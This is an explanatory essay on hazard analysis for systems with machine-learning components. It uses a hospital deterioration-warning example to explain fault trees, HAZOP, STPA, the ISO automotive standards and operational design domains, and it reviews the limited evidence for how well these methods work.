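Suppose the hazard on the ward is that a patient gets worse and nobody notices in time. The hospital sets a limit of 1% of deteriorating patients. The hazard occurs if no warning reaches a nurse *and* the routine round misses the patient. No warning reaches a nurse if the feed delivers no usable result, *or* the model's score is too low, *or* nobody sees the screen.

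| Basic event | Share of deteriorating patients affected |
|---|---|
| The feed delivers no usable result | 1% |
| Nobody sees the screen | 2% |
| The model's score is too low | *m* |
| The routine round misses the patient | 10% |

If these events are independent, the hospital meets its target when

[1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × (1 − *m*)] × 0.10 ≤ 0.01

The model may therefore miss at most 7.2% of deteriorating patients. This limit depends on the rest of the ward. If the hospital cuts its rounds so that they miss 20% of these patients, the limit falls to 2.1%. If the rounds miss 40%, no model is good enough, because failures in the feed and the screen alone would leave about 1.2% of deteriorating patients unnoticed.

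The tree gives the hospital a specification for the model and a way to locate a fault later. Suppose that 2.3% of deteriorating patients go unnoticed. If the model misses 5% of all deteriorating patients and the rounds miss 30%, the model is within its limit and the hospital should look at its rounds. The calculation would underestimate the risk if the events were related, for example because nurses look less carefully at patients when the screen shows no warning.

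Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use fault trees in this way for robots. They express a classifier's limit as the probability λ that it misclassifies a randomly chosen input:

λ = ∫ *I*(*x*) Op(*x*) d*x*

Here *I*(*x*) is 1 if the model misclassifies input *x* and 0 otherwise, and Op(*x*) describes how likely that input is in actual use. Suppose the ward's model misses 4% of deteriorating surgical patients and 12% of deteriorating medical patients. If three quarters of the deteriorating patients in the test are surgical, the model misses 6% overall and passes. On a ward where three quarters are medical, it misses 10% and exceeds the limit.

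The 1% target has to come from outside the tree. Dong and colleagues found no generally accepted target for systems with learned components, but they list principles from other fields. French railway law, for instance, requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For many systems, Dong and colleagues favour comparing performance with that of an average human. A hospital could apply either principle by requiring the warnings and rounds together to miss no more patients than rounds alone did before.

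A fault tree can contain only events that somebody has thought of. To find more of them, Dong and colleagues first carry out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which experts apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "part of" to each step of a process. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) extends this method to how a model is made and to its internal structure. Its example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock. If the vehicle follows an erratic path, analysts can trace the hazard to the wider system or to the model. The camera may send no data, in which case a separate acoustic guidance system could help, or the model may misclassify what it sees because people labelled its training pictures wrongly.

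### Treating safety as a problem of control

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas set out in a handbook, also starts from the harm but doesn't assume that anything fails. It treats the system as a set of controllers (programs, people or organisations), each of which acts on something and receives feedback about it. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) describe the method's four steps in *From Silos to Systems*.

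Suppose the ward's nurses complain about repeated warnings, so the hospital adds a rule. When a nurse presses a button to acknowledge a warning, the software suppresses further warnings about that patient for four hours, unless the score exceeds 0.9.

1. **Losses and hazards.** The analysts list what the system must not cause, such as a patient's death. They then list the states that could lead to it, such as a patient getting worse while nobody able to help knows. Turning the hazard around gives a constraint: somebody able to help must know in time.
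2. **Control structure.** They draw a diagram of who or what controls what. The software controls what the screen shows, using the model's scores and the nurses' button presses as feedback. The nurses control the patient's care, and the ward manager controls the rule.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** They ask when each action, or its absence, could lead to a hazard.
4. **Causes.** They look for reasons why a controller might take each unsafe action, and turn the answers into safety requirements.

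In the third step, the analysts consider four ways in which suppressing a warning could be unsafe:

| What the software does | What could happen |
|---|---|
| It doesn't suppress a warning when it should. | Repeats about one patient crowd out a warning about another. |
| It suppresses a warning that should appear. | A patient gets sharply worse an hour after the acknowledgement, and the screen shows nothing. |
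| It suppresses at the wrong time or in the wrong order. | The four hours begin before a nurse has seen the first warning. |
| It suppresses for too long or stops too soon. | The four hours run past a change of shift, and the next nurse never learns of the warning. |

The next table looks for causes of the second case, in which a necessary warning doesn't appear.

| Where control breaks down | Possible cause | Where the fault lies |
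|---|---|---|
| The software's decision | The limit of 0.9 is so high that most patients who get worse never reach it. | Integration |
| Its feedback from the nurse | A nurse pressed the button only to stop the noise, but the software treats this as a visit to the bedside. | Integration |
| Its feedback from the model | The patient should score 0.95 but scores 0.6. | The model, unless the feed gave it wrong numbers |
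| The route to the screen | The software lifts the suppression, but its message to the screen gets lost. | Integration |
| The screen | It has room for only ten warnings and drops this one. | Integration |

The hospital could then require the software to start the four-hour period only after a nurse records a bedside visit. This would help even if every program and nurse were doing what the hospital had asked.

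Wrong feedback also caused a major outage at Google in 2021, which the company's engineers describe in an article for USENIX, an association of computing professionals. A program reduced the computing resources reserved for services that seemed not to need them. It received a figure that was too low for one critical service and, as designed, calculated a quota far below what the service was using. Google delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but no one was told it was pending. The engineers had paid more attention to the calculation than to its inputs. A hospital could make the same mistake if it tested its model thoroughly but barely tested its data feed.

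### What STPA has found in machine-learning systems

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three systems that use machine learning. One predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies in the Netherlands. Another adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes, and the third turns text into pictures for artists. They drew three control diagrams for each system.

One hazard in the sepsis system is that a clinician could misdiagnose a baby after trusting or misreading an imperfect alert. An audit of the model alone could find acceptable accuracy and miss this hazard. A hazard analysis can trace a misdiagnosis to several possible causes: the data team may have left out an important kind of case, the training may have been inadequate, or the clinician may not have understood the alert. It can also show that two of these had to occur together for the misdiagnosis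 to happen.

They also found that a part's role can change. An alert normally informs a doctor, who decides what to do. If the hospital requires doctors to act on every alert, the alert system in effect controls the doctor. The model is the same in both cases, so only an analysis that includes the hospital's policy would reveal the difference.

This is evidence that analysts can use STPA on such systems, but not that it finds most of their hazards. One analyst did all three analyses, though colleagues and outside experts checked them. For the sepsis system, the analyst relied mainly on a published paper and a preliminary meeting with the developers. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the analyst's choices and suggest having several analysts compare their lists.

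Researchers have since extended STPA to other kinds of AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies it to the risk that people lose control of AI systems. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the method to models that learn by trial and error. It adds systematic tests in simulation, but these can miss rare cases, and the paper does not guarantee that the analysis is complete.

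The work is slow and requires training that most software developers lack. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) propose using a language model for part of it. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to analyse an assistant that recommends hiking trails. The model helped them list 20 groups of people with a stake in the assistant, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2.

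Some of these hazards are useful to identify, such as recommending a trail in dangerous conditions. Others concern weak personalisation, which few people would call a safety problem. The method also exposed a flaw in one of the researchers' own safeguards. They had planned a screen for monitoring the assistant but hadn't made sure anybody would look at it, so they added automatic alerts and a monthly check on the person responsible.

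The proposal comes from a position paper with one worked example. The language model produced its list of hazards at low cost, but Hong and colleagues didn't compare it with one by safety experts, so we don't know how many serious hazards it missed. They want developers to judge which hazards matter, and warn that people without safety training may rely on the model too much and analyze hazards superficially.

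### How the rules for road vehicles divide the problem

Carmakers have written standards for deciding which hazards to look for. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes three that are relevant to cars with learned components. The examples in the table are invented.

| Standard | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems | A loose cable cuts off the camera's picture. |
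| ISO 21448 | Hazards from functions that work as designed but aren't good enough | The camera works, but low sun hides a pedestrian. |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The safety of AI components, alongside the other two standards | The training pictures include too few people pushing bicycles. |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily the people involved could control it. These ratings determine how rigorous the development must be. But the standard doesn't cover hazards in which nothing malfunctions, as when a Tesla near Williston hit a truck crossing its path.

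*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examined how well the standard's first edition suited machine learning. The standard defined a hazard as harm "caused by malfunctioning behaviour", and the paper argued that the definition should also cover harm caused when a driver overestimates the automation and stops paying attention. The standard also assumed that engineers could specify each component completely, but nobody can write a complete rule for recognising a pedestrian, so developers use training examples, which are always incomplete. About 40% of the standard's 34 techniques for checking individual pieces of software, such as forbidding the use of one variable name for several purposes, didn't apply to a learned model.

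They also advised against training a single model to turn sensor data directly into steering commands. Such a system has no stable parts that engineers can examine separately, so they would have difficulty tracing a hazard to a particular part.

Some of these gaps have narrowed. ISO 26262 is still "fault-oriented", as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) puts it, but ISO 21448 now covers what *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls "correct but inadequate function". ISO/PAS 8800 adds a process for developing AI components. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), it recommends deriving their safety requirements partly from weaknesses that appear in operation. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving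 Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO/TS 5083 addresses automated driving in which the driver is no longer the fallback.

Engineers don't always need every safety standard. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) studies a model that estimates how much charge a car's battery has left. The paper applies only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 because the system has no complex sensors.

ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already turned the acceptable risk for the whole car into maximum error rates for the AI component, as the ward's fault tree did for its system. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that the older standards don't provide this step for cars that drive themselves under some conditions but may ask a person to take over. Without these limits, a carmaker can follow the process for AI components and still not know how many errors the rest of the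 car can tolerate.

The standards don't separate the model from its integration. A programming mistake that drops a unit is a fault under ISO 26262, although it lies in the integration. A shortcoming under ISO 21448 may lie in the model, such as a detector that misses pedestrians in fog, or in the integration, such as a decision to let the car drive in fog.

### The conditions for which a system is designed

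A limit on a model's errors applies only within the system's operational design domain, the conditions the system is designed to work in. For a car, the domain might be motorways by day in good weather. For the ward's system, it could be adult patients whose lactate is reported in milligrams per decilitre. Checking these conditions whenever equipment changed would probably have revealed that the lactate unit had been lost.

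The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a body that advises the US government on science, says that a system should ideally detect when it has left its domain and refuse to operate. But the detector that does this may itself depend on a model that makes mistakes. Suppose a car may drive itself only in clear weather, and 200 of its 10,000 hours on the road are foggy. A detector that recognises fog 95% of the time and raises a false alarm in 3% of clear hours would let the car drive for 10 hours in fog and stop it for 294 hours in clear weather. Making the detector more sensitive would reduce the hours driven in fog but increase the hours stopped in clear weather.

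Even inside its domain, a car may encounter a kind of vehicle that nobody included in the training data. Developers can train a model to detect unfamiliar objects, but a model tends to learn only the features it needed for its training examples, so it may miss what makes a new object different. The National Academies conclude that developers can't check before deployment whether the unfamiliar objects in their tests resemble those the system will encounter.

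The domain is much harder to define for a general-purpose model. A carmaker can list roads and weather, but people can ask a language model or an image generator for almost anything. When Rismani and colleagues analysed the image generators, they found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary for deciding which hazards anyone could control. They instead analysed a specific use, an artist making and publishing a storyboard, which let them examine what the artist types, what the safety filters block and who decides to publish.

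An integrator can narrow a general model's domain in the same way. The online shop could limit its assistant to questions about orders and to refunds of up to €50. Ordinary software can enforce the refund limit, but deciding whether a message is about an order usually takes another model, which will sometimes be wrong. The domain may also become outdated when the supplier updates the model. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) therefore proposes a constraint requiring advanced AI systems to detect when a model's abilities exceed what its safeguards were designed for, and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

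### Do the methods find integration faults in practice?

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared FMEA, fault trees and STPA in an experiment with 21 students. They divided the students into three groups of seven and trained them in each method. Each group then analysed the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different method each time to list safety requirements.

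| Method | Average share of all the requirements listed | Average share of the types of requirement covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA took about a third longer than a fault tree but produced nearly twice as many requirements. The differences in the number of requirements were statistically significant, but each group handed in one joint list per system, so the comparison rests on nine lists, three for each method. The shares in the first column add up to 100%, which suggests they measure each list's length relative to the others. A longer list isn't necessarily better, and the researchers had no independent list of the requirements each system needed. None of the three systems included a machine-learning model, and most of the students had little experience of safety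 analysis.

Google's engineers have used STPA on real systems and report that it found hundreds of scenarios that could have led to problems. They report that each analysis took weeks of engineering work. Klein (2025), in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, says that the method caught design flaws that traditional methods had missed and saved months of rework. These are a company's accounts of its own success, and they don't include how many of the scenarios involved machine learning. It is also impossible to know how many would have become outages if the engineers hadn't addressed them.

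The National Academies' report supports the case for analysing the whole system. It finds that learned components have significant error rates and fall short of the standards for safety-critical systems, so the rest of the system has to allow for their mistakes. It recommends dividing the domain into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, setting stricter error limits where mistakes would do more harm, and having a separate team collect its own test data. These are sensible responses to known problems, but the report's chapter on system engineering doesn't measure how well any method analyses the whole system, or compare systems built this way with others.

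None of these studies gave several teams the same machine-learning system with known integration faults and counted how many each method found, although Paul and Nandy planted faults in a similar way to test their remedies. The studies also didn't measure how many of the listed hazards were false alarms, or whether analyzed systems did less harm in use. A hospital that uses STPA on its warning system therefore has good reason to expect a longer list of possible causes than it would get from testing the model alone, but it has no figure for how many patients this will protect.
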